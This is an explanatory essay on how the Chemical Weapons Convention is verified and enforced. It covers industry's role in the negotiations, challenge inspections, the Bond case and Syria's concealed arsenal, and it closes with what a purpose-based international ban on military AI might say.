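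The most serious finding is an "uncertainty". Inspectors record one when missing records prevent a mass balance or when they could not see enough of the site to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. UKNA says these findings are very rare but suggest to other governments that the state is not complying. An uncertainty means that the state has failed to show that it has no weapon at the site, not that inspectors found one.

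### What a clean report establishes

If the pesticide plant gets a clean report, other governments know that its declaration was broadly accurate and that a trained team saw no sign of Schedule 1 chemicals in the areas it visited. This is good evidence about that plant at that time. The evidence is stronger if the inspectors took samples, because a company might hide equipment in five days, but removing every trace of a chemical from pipes and drains is harder.

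The report contains less about purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors at Schedule 2 sites to verify that nobody has diverted the chemicals to weapons. At Schedule 3 sites, it requires them only to confirm the declaration and look for Schedule 1 chemicals. A phosgene producer could therefore pass inspection even if one of its customers was filling shells with the gas. In practice, inspectors may go somewhat further, since UKNA tells Schedule 3 companies to expect a mass balance that includes sales and exports. That would show which customer bought the phosgene, but not what the customer did with it.

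A clean report also gives limited assurance about unlisted poisons. If the pesticide plant made a nerve agent that was on no schedule, neither the search for Schedule 1 chemicals nor the standard sampling test would cover it. Inspectors might still notice unusual safety equipment or a product with no plausible buyer.

An inspection's result also doesn't hold for long. A plant with flexible equipment could switch to another product after the inspectors leave, and based on the 2015 figures, the average OCPF would wait decades for its next inspection.

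The most obvious way to avoid routine inspectors is to make the weapon at an undeclared site. Routine inspections still make this harder, because a government that keeps weapons work out of its declared plants has to build and staff a separate one, and buy raw materials without leaving a gap in another company's mass balance or trade figures. Routine inspectors have no right to enter the undeclared plant, so another State Party would have to suspect the site and request a challenge inspection.

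## Why chemical companies accepted inspection

Part of the US chemical industry made poison gas in the First World War, and it later lobbied successfully to stop the Senate from ratifying the Geneva Protocol. In 1997 the industry's main trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into its members' plants. By then the association had been involved in the negotiations for almost twenty years.

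### Industry's part in the negotiations

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, traces the industry's change of attitude to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could damage their image. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose 180 members owned more than 90 per cent of US production capacity, began supporting talks on a ban. In 1987 its board formally committed the industry to work for the treaty, and executives from ten large companies met US officials regularly to discuss unresolved points.

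The Geneva talks stalled during the 1980s. According to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*, negotiators could not agree how to separate weapons chemicals from industrial ones or how to verify a ban. Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister, tried to break the impasse by chairing a conference of governments and industry in Canberra in September 1989. Prime Minister Hawke (1989) counted 65 governments there, and the industry delegates represented about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production.

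Companies had disagreed about inspections, largely because they feared for their trade secrets. The last obstacle at the Canberra conference was developing countries' worry that a ban would hold back their economies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. The industry delegates eventually issued a joint pledge to help governments achieve a ban. The conference also led to an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva and advised the negotiators on how chemical plants work.

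The draft treaty concentrated inspections on plants that made known dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed opening every plant in the world capable of making warfare agents or their precursors to random inspection. Inspectors would rarely visit any one plant, and Western companies would no longer carry most of the burden. The US government first favoured the idea, then retreated because it would have exposed sensitive military sites. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower rule. The negotiators adopted a reduced version, under which inspectors now visit plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals.

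Governments and companies also tested inspections at working plants. Australia reported on a trial in its chemical industry in 1986, according to the archive CBW Events, and the United States had completed at least two trials by June 1990. Some of these exercises showed that a test sensitive enough to catch a violator could also reveal a company's secrets to a competitor. At a hearing printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Kathleen Bailey, a former US arms control official, described two mock inspections of chemical plants. At one plant, inspectors could detect a batch of a chemical at least three weeks after production had ended. At the other, soil and water from outside the buildings revealed the product and some details of how the company made it.

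### Why companies wanted a treaty

Companies had little money at stake in weapons. The US industry no longer made them by 1978, and the Office of Technology Assessment lists this as one of the CMA's three reasons for supporting a ban. The industry's behaviour in the 1920s, when it had military business to protect, suggests that the lack of such business mattered a great deal. This explains why companies did not fight the treaty, but not why they put so much work into it.

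The CMA's second reason was that governments might agree a treaty without its help, and by taking part it could influence the inspection rules. Its third was that companies would look good if they supported a ban and very bad if they opposed one.

Events in the 1980s increased the risk to companies' reputations. Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale in its war with Iran, and investigators linked the spread of these weapons to sales by private companies. The West German company Imhausen helped Libya build a plant at Rabta. The preface to Vrije Universiteit Brussel and GRIP's *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (1991), the proceedings of a Brussels conference, describes the 1989 crisis over that plant as a sign of how alarming the spread of chemical weapons had become. The Iran-Iraq war cannot have started the US industry's change of mind, because the CMA supported a ban two years before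 the war began. But the 1987 board decision and the Canberra pledge both came after Iraq's attacks, which fits the view that the war made companies more active.

Export controls also gave companies a commercial reason to accept inspection. A British minister told Parliament in July 1989 that Britain and several other producing countries had restricted exports until governments could agree a full ban (Hansard, 1989). Companies in these countries could lose orders to competitors elsewhere. Frederick Webber, the CMA's president, told senators in 1997 that US controls were the toughest in the world and that the treaty would apply high US standards to other nations.

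Opponents thought the industry had a less respectable motive for supporting the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper from a conservative US think tank, raised the prospect of increased sales of dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber was outraged by such charges. A milder version of the charge has some support. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that the treaty might eventually loosen controls on trade with some States Parties, and called this a strong incentive for the industry. But William Reinsch, the US official in charge of export controls, told the Senate that the treaty would not require the United States to relax its controls on Iran or Libya.

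### Trade restrictions and the Senate vote

The treaty also penalises countries that stay outside it. It banned trade with them in Schedule 1 chemicals from the start and in Schedule 2 chemicals from April 2000. For exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to these countries, the buyer's government must certify that the chemicals will be used peacefully.

In 1997 this gave US companies an urgent reason to want ratification. The treaty was about to enter into force with or without the United States, and most of the industry's large trading partners had joined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC* reproduces a letter in which Webber warned of "hundreds of millions" in lost overseas sales.

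His figures were inconsistent and disputed. In late 1996 the CMA estimated that the ban on Schedule 2 trade would affect $600 million a year in exports. In March 1997 it gave an upper limit of $227 million. At the April hearing, Webber said the right figure was $500 million to $600 million, but for exports and imports together. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and an opponent of the treaty, said that the pesticide amiton made up more than half of the estimate and went mostly to countries that had not ratified. If so, the ban would not have affected much of this trade, because it does not apply between two countries outside the treaty. Webber promised an analysis, but it was not ready when the committee printed the record.

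Even $600 million would have been 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in exports. The trade ban helps explain the lobbying in 1997, but not why the CMA had supported a treaty since 1978.

The Senate approved ratification by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). The treaty entered into force five days later.

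### The protection companies received

Article VI, paragraph 11 requires States Parties to avoid hampering economic or technological development, or trade in chemicals for permitted purposes, when they carry out the industry rules. This answered the developing countries' main worry at Canberra, although they and the exporting countries still disagree about what it requires. The Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinate their export controls, maintained in 1994 that its members' licensing was consistent with the treaty's trade provisions because it blocked only help with weapons. Kelle reported in UNIDIR's journal in 2002 that critics saw the group as contrary to the treaty's promise of free trade. The treaty left in place some of the uneven controls that it might have replaced.

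The treaty's Confidentiality Annex protects information that companies and governments give to the OPCW. It is as binding as the treaty's articles, according to the U.S. government's analysis. OPCW staff may see confidential data only if they need it for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The Director-General must investigate suspected breaches, can discipline staff and may waive an offender's legal immunity. But the annex says the OPCW is not liable for a breach by its staff, so a company whose process leaked could not claim compensation from the organisation.

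The treaty also sets time limits on most routine inspections and lets governments reject individual inspectors in advance. For a Schedule 2 site, the government and the OPCW normally negotiate a facility agreement with the company's help. The agreement specifies which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read and where they may take samples.

### Managed access step by step

The treaty sets out managed access, its rules for shielding secrets from inspectors, most fully for challenge inspections, but governments also use it during routine ones. Suppose a company uses a secret catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction:

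1. The company tells its government's escorts what it wants to protect and where it is.
2. The escorts and the inspectors negotiate how much access the inspectors will have to each part of the site.
3. The company removes papers, covers equipment and logs off computers. The government may also limit chemical analysis to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present, or let the inspectors pick a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.
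4. If the inspectors cannot have full access, the government must make every reasonable effort to answer their concern by other means. The company might give them samples of the raw material and the finished product, but not of the mixture that contains the catalyst.
5. If the inspectors still cannot rule out a violation, they say so in their report.

Under the fourth step, a company cannot cite secrecy as a reason to refuse to discuss a reactor, though it can choose how to show that the reactor is harmless.

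Industry's concerns only partly explain managed access and the Confidentiality Annex, though *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Standfield, 2021) attributes both to them. The Office of Technology Assessment found that although US negotiators often spoke of trade secrets, protecting military and intelligence sites was a much greater problem in the talks.

### Which companies paid most

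Large companies could absorb the extra work fairly easily. US environmental rules already cost the industry about $4.9 billion a year, and one manufacturer had around 1,700 of its 50,000 employees working mostly on reports to regulators. Small companies had fewer people to do the extra paperwork, and many did not know about the treaty. When the US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on it in 1993, only 110 took part.

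The risk to trade secrets also varied between companies. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Houston company with about 200 employees, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that makers of bulk chemicals such as ethylene compete on scale and location, because they can license their processes or find them in published literature. A specialty company like Dixie, he said, competes on methods it has developed itself, and an inspector who watched one of its reactors could learn the temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time. Reinsch replied that an agreement with the inspectors could keep them away from such areas, and that Dixie would not face a routine inspection for at least three years.

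Johnson thought an inspection might cost up to $50,000. Sterling Chemicals expected to spend at least $200,000 to $300,000 preparing for and managing one, although another of its executives had signed the CMA's letter in support of the treaty. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil company, estimated that reporting could cost $500,000 a year at its three refineries. That estimate was probably far too high, because the company assumed it would have to report chlorine, ammonia and other inorganic chemicals that are not on any schedule.

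These were forecasts by companies that had never had an OPCW inspection. The industry's later support suggests that the costs were tolerable, at least for the companies its associations represent. At the OPCW's 2018 Review Conference, van Sloten declared the "unwavering support" of an international council whose members account for over 90 per cent of global chemical sales (van Sloten, 2018, *Statement René van Sloten on behalf of Marco Mensink*).

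### The limits the United States kept

The US Constitution protects companies against unreasonable searches. During the ratification debate, President Clinton announced an agreement with senators to require a warrant for any involuntary search of a US business under the treaty (Clinton 1997, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). This is compatible with the treaty, which requires governments to give inspectors as much access as their constitutions allow.

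Two other limits are harder to reconcile with the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the President may refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection could threaten national security. The treaty gives no government such a veto and does not allow reservations to its articles. The Act also forbids sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad, a condition the Senate had already set in 1997.

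The rule that samples must stay in the United States matters most when the evidence is unclear. A violator might clean its equipment, or use it to make a pesticide that resembles a nerve agent, and inspectors might not be able to tell what had happened using their portable instruments. The treaty provides for analysis at outside laboratories in such cases. If the samples can't leave, other governments have to rely on a laboratory in the country under suspicion.

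Critics of the exemptions fear that other governments will copy them. Before Congress passed the Act, Bailey similarly warned senators that if the United States rejected challenge inspections on constitutional grounds, other nations would follow its example. A presidential veto is easier to copy than a constitutional objection, because a government needs only to claim a threat to its security. The veto is untested against challenge inspections because, according to UKNA, no State Party has ever requested one.

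### Conditions for a similar bargain

The chemical industry's acceptance of inspection depended on conditions that someone could look for in another industry:

- **Revenue:** Companies earn little from the activity that the treaty would ban. If it is a large part of their business, they are likely to resist, as US chemical companies did in the 1920s.
- **Reputation:** The public blames the whole industry when one company's product helps someone commit an atrocity.
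- **Competition:** Some companies already face controls that their foreign rivals escape, so a common rule would help them.
- **Market access:** Companies in countries outside the treaty lose customers or supplies. This requires large markets inside the treaty and a product whose trade governments can control.
- **Secrets:** Inspectors can check compliance without learning what gives a company its advantage. Bulk chemical makers met this condition better than specialty companies did.
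- **Organisation:** A few associations speak for most of the industry's output and have staff who can negotiate technical rules.
- **State secrecy:** Governments are willing to let foreigners see the sites in question. Companies cannot deliver this condition themselves, and the United States met it only in part.

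## How violations are investigated and punished

When someone seems to hold a toxic chemical for an unlawful purpose, the case normally goes to the police, because the Convention leaves each government to enforce the ban on its own people and companies. If the suspect is a government, other governments can turn to the OPCW, which can ask for an explanation, send inspectors and sometimes identify who was responsible, but has much less power to act on what it finds.

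### What national law has to cover

Under Article VI, paragraph 2, a government must restrict all toxic chemicals and precursors under its jurisdiction or control to permitted purposes, whether they are scheduled, like sarin, or unscheduled, like chlorine. The paragraph mentions the schedules only in its second sentence, which deals with verification. Article VII requires each state to prohibit people and companies from doing anything the Convention forbids a state to do, and to set criminal penalties. The state must also apply those penalties to its own citizens abroad, so a chemist who makes nerve agent in a country with no such law can still be prosecuted at home.

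By 31 July 2025, 166 of the 193 States Parties had reported passing laws to carry out the Convention, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The laws of 130 states cover everything on the OPCW's basic list, which includes the treaty's definitions, controls on toxic as well as scheduled chemicals, penalties, and crimes by citizens abroad. The laws of the other 36 have gaps. The remaining 27 states have either passed no law or not told the OPCW about one. In 2003, only 42 states had laws covering every key area, although the OPCW has since changed its criteria.

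These figures come from governments' own reports. Only 136 answered the OPCW's request for an update in 2025, and the OPCW generally kept the previous entry for the others. Of the 27 states with no reported law, 9 replied. Some governments find it hard to fit the treaty's definitions into a general penal code. A few rely on a clause that gives treaty terms the same meaning in domestic law. This brings in the general-purpose criterion by reference, but a prosecutor has to know that it is there.

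### Bond v. United States

The United States copied the criterion into its criminal code almost word for word, and the Supreme Court had to decide how broadly it applied. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her best friend, Myrlinda Haynes. She took an arsenic compound from her employer and bought potassium dichromate, a chemical used in printing photographs, on Amazon. Over several months she spread both chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and front doorknob. Haynes usually noticed the powder and avoided it, and her only injury was a minor thumb burn.

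Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon, and she received six years in prison. Their case followed the definition. Both chemicals can kill in high enough doses, so they were toxic chemicals, and hurting a rival is not a peaceful purpose. Bond did not intend to kill Haynes, but the definition does not require that.

All nine justices voted in *Bond v. United States* (2014) to overturn the conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover a local assault that state law could handle. He relied on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" and on the division of power between the federal government and the states. He wrote that preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government to "reach into the kitchen cupboard". Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the definition plainly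 covered what Bond had done, but he would have ruled that Congress had no constitutional power to punish it.

Scalia read the words more accurately, but the prosecutors' reading would have turned almost any attempt to hurt someone with a household product into a chemical weapons case. The criterion forbids every purpose not on its list of permitted ones, so it covers attacks made out of personal spite as well as war. A ban limited to a list of warfare agents would not have covered Bond's chemicals.

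Legislators could add a minimum level of harm, but it would be hard to set. A minimum quantity would let an assassin escape punishment, since the Novichok used in Salisbury would have fitted in a perfume bottle. Roberts set no figure. He considered the chemicals and the circumstances together, and left acts of war, assassination and terrorism within the statute. His approach gives a sensible result for Bond, but makes it harder to predict whether the statute covers cases that lie between hers and an assassination.

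### Requests for clarification

Under Article IX, a government that doubts another's compliance should, whenever possible, first ask it for an explanation. The other government has 10 days to answer. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within two days and asked several of them questions of its own.

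A government can also send its request through the Executive Council, which must pass it on within 24 hours. If the answer is inadequate, the government can ask the Council to obtain a fuller one or to have the Director-General set up a group of experts. A government that still has doubts after 60 days can request a special session of the Conference.

The war in Sudan has shown how slowly investigations can move. In June 2025, a *Note Verbale* from Mauritania's Permanent Mission to the OPCW asked the Council to consider other states' reports of chemical weapons use there. Chad and Benin also sought clarification, according to Dabanga's *African human rights commission urges further probe*. Sudan denies the allegations, including that its army used chlorine. Seventeen months after Mauritania's request, the UK government was still calling on Sudan to finish a national investigation and share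 the results.

Sudan also sits on the Council that is examining the allegations. It will lose its seat in May 2027 because African states left it out of their new line-up, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

### Challenge inspections

A government that does not want to wait for answers can request a challenge inspection of any place in another State Party, declared or not. The suspected state has no right to refuse. Suppose one government believes that another is filling shells with phosgene in a warehouse beside a plastics plant. The treaty sets this timetable:

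1. The accusing government sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General, with the information behind its suspicion.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The accuser and the accused cannot vote.
3. The Director-General gives the suspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border or airport.
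4. The accuser has drawn a perimeter around the site. The suspected state has 24 hours from the inspectors' arrival to propose a different one, but it must enclose the whole of the original area.
5. The inspectors must reach the perimeter within 36 hours of entering the country. The two sides may then spend up to 72 hours negotiating the boundary. If they fail to agree, the suspected state's version stands.
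6. The inspectors must get inside within 108 hours of entering the country. They may then inspect for 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Eleven members can prevent that by abstaining or staying away. If the rule had instead required a majority to start an inspection, a suspected state would have needed the support of far fewer members to block one.

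Despite the 12 hours' notice, a suspected state that uses every delay can keep inspectors from entering the site until 120 hours after the notice, which is as much warning as an ordinary pesticide plant receives before a routine inspection. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the state must start recording vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors can search most vehicles once they reach the perimeter. It would therefore be difficult to remove truckloads of shells unseen, but staff would have time to clean equipment and destroy papers. The state can also use managed access inside the perimeter.

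No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, probably in part because the accuser has to supply evidence that could expose a spy or a method of surveillance. The accuser also risks its credibility. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspected state can present their report as proof of innocence, and the Council may make the accuser pay costs if it judges the request an abuse. The accused may also respond by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites.

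Governments also have less risky ways to make an accusation. The United States announced in 2025 that Sudan had used chemical weapons in 2024. It imposed sanctions, and in its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) it asked Sudan to declare its production facilities and munitions. A challenge inspection could have tested the claim, but Sudan is at war, and the inspectors would have needed to know where to look.

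Because no one has requested an inspection, it is hard to judge whether the procedure deters anyone. The possibility of an inspection may deter some governments from building a secret plant, but that threat weakens the longer no one requests one.

### Investigations of alleged use

An attack leaves victims, soil and fragments to examine, so the accuser doesn't have to guess where to search. A State Party that says it has come under chemical attack can ask the OPCW for help under Article X. The Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours and report within another 72, although the investigation can be extended. A government can also invite OPCW experts to collect samples on its territory, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning and Ukraine has done during the war.

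If the attack happened in a country outside the Convention, the UN Secretary-General can investigate with the OPCW's help. UN inspectors were in Damascus for such an investigation in August 2013, before Syria joined, when rockets carrying sarin struck the nearby suburb of Ghouta. They confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not let them say who had fired the rockets.

### Syria joins and keeps part of its arsenal

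The attack on Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people, according to Flatoff (2026) in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. The United States threatened air strikes in response. President Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to give up its chemical weapons to avert the strikes, under pressure from Russia and the United States, according to The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says*. Syria acceded to the Convention on 14 September 2013, and the treaty took effect for Syria a month later.

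Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships carried out of the country in 2014 for destruction. It also declared 27 production facilities, all since destroyed. But OPCW staff found gaps and contradictions in the declaration almost from the beginning. By May 2026 they had raised 26 issues and resolved only 7, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The rest involved potentially large quantities of warfare agents and munitions that Syria might have hidden.

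By the spring of 2014, within months of Syria joining the Convention, its government forces were dropping chlorine from helicopters. Removing the declared stockpile had not affected their supply, because chlorine is not on any of the Convention's schedules and Syria could lawfully keep it for its waterworks. In April that year the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission, which concluded that attackers had repeatedly used chlorine as a weapon in three northern villages.

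The use of chlorine is difficult to prove by chemical analysis alone, because the gas disperses quickly and many of the compounds it leaves have other possible sources. Investigators therefore combined samples with medical records, interviews and the remains of cylinders. A cylinder with fins, found under a hole in a roof, is strong evidence that the chlorine was meant as a weapon.

### Naming the attacker

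The Fact-Finding Mission could establish that an attack had happened but had no mandate to name the attacker. The UN Security Council gave that task to a joint UN and OPCW team in 2015. The team attributed several chlorine attacks and the April 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun to Syrian government forces. It attributed mustard gas attacks to the Islamic State group. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, and the team stopped work in late 2017.

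Other governments moved the task to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the Conference created the Investigation and Identification Team, again to name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia argued that the Conference had exceeded its powers and that only the Security Council could assign blame. Syria refused to deal with the team, so the investigators worked from outside the country, using samples, satellite images, witnesses and munitions experts.

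In its first report, in April 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the village of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. In January 2023 it attributed the chlorine attack on Douma, which killed 43 people in April 2018, to the same air force. Syria and Russia said the scene in Douma had been staged. Two former OPCW inspectors also disputed the Fact-Finding Mission's conclusions about the attack. The attribution team examined the staging theory and rejected it.

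### The suspension of Syria's rights

The Ltamenah findings led to the OPCW's first penalty against a member. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites behind the attacks, resolve the open questions about its declaration and report all its remaining chemical weapons, including any "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". The Council was applying the general-purpose criterion directly, since Syria had to report chlorine it meant to use as a weapon but not the chlorine in its waterworks.

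Syria did none of this. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that in April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council or hold office in the organisation. It remained a member and kept all its duties.

### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. At one site, inspectors sampled rotting buried barrels and found two chemical warfare agents. At another, near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

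In May 2026, a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets were of the type fired at Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

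The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, says 67 states supported the proposal. Syria had not met the conditions set in 2021, and as late as 24 May the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none of the required measures. But in November 2025 the Conference had allowed the Council to act on "any progress made", according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The Conference added that the decision set no precedent.

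A month later, in August, inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 aerial bombs. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that these were the first chemical munitions whose destruction in Syria the OPCW had verified since 2014, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The bombs belonged to Category 3, which Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) defines as unfilled munitions and other equipment. They counted as chemical weapons because of their design, but they were empty, so destroying them removed no poison.

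More may still be hidden. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a "100-percent accurate" declaration (Flatoff). Assad's officials hid or destroyed records, and Israeli air strikes have damaged some sites.

### Did the Convention fail in Syria?

Syria is the strongest evidence that the Convention can fail to prevent chemical attacks. The government joined, helped destroy its declared stockpile under international supervision, and went on gassing people for years. It also kept other weapons, which inspectors suspected but found only because rebels won the civil war. The general-purpose criterion made the chlorine attacks illegal, but the Convention had no way to keep ordinary chlorine from an army that wanted to use it as a weapon.

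Defenders of the treaty can point to the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria handed over. Without the Convention and the threat of force behind it, Assad would have had them throughout the war. Syria's membership also helped persuade other governments that he was responsible for chemical attacks, because the handover gave laboratories samples of Syria's chemicals for comparison. The joint UN and OPCW team found that the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun had most likely been made with a precursor from Syria's stockpile, which was hard to reconcile with Syria's claim that rebels were responsible.

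There is therefore good evidence that the Convention made it possible to prove violations, although proof was slow. The report that named the Syrian air force came nearly five years after the attack on Douma. It is much harder to argue that the Convention brought serious consequences for violators. Losing a vote in The Hague did not stop Assad from hiding his weapons. The United States bombed Syrian targets after the Khan Shaykhun attack in 2017, but the Douma attack followed a year later. If the findings lead to serious punishment, it will probably come from the courts, which still could not reach the perpetrators if Assad had won the war.

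Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, welcomed the new Syrian government's cooperation in September 2026 but said Moscow had "reasonable doubts" about the findings against the Assad government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The OPCW cannot make a government accept its conclusions. But most governments did accept them, and the 2021 vote would have been much harder to win with only American or French intelligence as evidence.

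### What the OPCW cannot do

Only a State Party, not the OPCW, can request a challenge inspection. If soldiers keep inspectors out of a site, the inspectors can only report it. The OPCW also needs a mandate from governments before it can name an attacker. Its attribution team covers only Syria, so Britain is asking other states to support the same kind of investigation in Ukraine.

Under Article XII, the Conference can suspend a state's rights, as it did with Syria, and for serious violations it can recommend that members take collective measures such as sanctions. It cannot fine or expel a state. In especially grave cases, it must refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed proposed sanctions over Syria's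 chemical attacks. A permanent member could also veto a resolution about its own alleged use of chemical weapons.

Individual governments impose most of the penalties instead. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the United States added to its sanctions on Sudan by barring airlines owned by the Sudanese government from flying to or from the United States. Such measures can hurt more than losing voting rights, but each government chooses its own targets and may spare an ally penalties it would impose on an enemy.

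Only courts can impose prison sentences. The OPCW gives its evidence on Syria to a UN body that builds case files for prosecutors. Syria's new government is holding 18 suspects, including senior officers, who face proceedings before a specialised court, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In any chlorine case, prosecutors will probably need to show how soldiers obtained, altered and dropped the cylinders, because possessing the gas was not in itself a crime.

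## What a purpose-based ban on AI would have to say

A purpose-based ban on AI would face the same difficulty as a chlorine prosecution, because almost any software that could serve a forbidden purpose also has lawful uses.

A direct copy of Article II would ban all AI models "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" and then list the permitted purposes. The Convention can keep its list of permitted military purposes short because it bans any use of chemicals' toxicity as a method of warfare. But armies lawfully use AI to plan supply routes, translate documents and search satellite images, so a list for AI would have to include most of its military uses.

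It would be simpler to list what is forbidden, as the EU's AI Act and AI companies' usage rules do. Such a clause might read:

1. No party may develop, acquire, transfer or use a prohibited AI system, or help anyone else to do so.
2. A prohibited AI system is any AI model, including one adapted from another model, that its holder intends for a prohibited purpose.
3. The ban also covers any weapon that someone specifically designed for a prohibited purpose, whether or not it contains AI.
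4. The prohibited purposes are to launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision, to attack people without human judgement, and to develop chemical or biological weapons.
5. A holder may rely on another purpose only as long as the type of model and the scale of its use are consistent with it.

Under the Convention, a government that holds a toxic chemical must be able to name a permitted purpose for it. Paragraph 4 of this draft reverses that default, so an accuser would have to show a forbidden purpose.

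### What the ban would apply to

The Convention identifies toxic chemicals by how they do harm, but AI has no comparable way of doing harm. A model produces text, numbers or images, which injure people only through something else, such as a missile or a poison. Standfield describes a similar problem in space, where almost any object can damage another and critics say nobody can define a space weapon. She suggests focusing on effects and intentions, for example by banning deliberate damage to space objects.

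The draft covers all AI models, including spam filters and chess programs, for the same reason. Article II's definition of a toxic chemical is similarly broad and includes ammonia. In both cases, the test of purpose permits ordinary uses.

Drafters could instead limit the ban to powerful models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to halt very large training runs. The limit would be set by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because tests of a model's capabilities can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Regulatory proposals often use 10^25 operations as a starting point. Developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute, so experts would revise the limit regularly, guided by broad capability tests.

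A compute limit would miss many of the systems that a ban by purpose has to cover. For example, software that picks out people in a drone's video can be small enough to run on the drone. A compute limit would work better for deciding which developers must report to a government, much as the Convention's schedules determine which chemical companies must report.

A ban could instead cover only AI systems joined to weapons. In September 2026, a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a definition of this kind. It describes weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life without intervention by a human operator.

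Aurel Sari examines the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair said the new phrase means the same, but Sari doubts this. He also warns that "capable" could cover sensors and analysis software that merely might contribute to an attack. States might then have to review the legality of that equipment as if it were a weapon.

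A definition built around weapons would also leave out a model that designs poisons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) points out that not all autonomous weapons use AI, so a ban limited to AI would miss some of them. The draft therefore has separate paragraphs for models and weapons.

### Which purposes states might forbid

Automated nuclear launch is the narrowest candidate for a ban. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, but it suggests that a ban on automated launch would require the two governments to give up little they want. The ban would not cover software that warns of an incoming attack. A president with a few minutes to respond would still make the decision, but may have no way to check whether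 the warning is correct.

Attacks on people are more contentious. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously risk breaking the laws of war. For instance, a machine would have to recognise that a soldier was wounded or trying to surrender.

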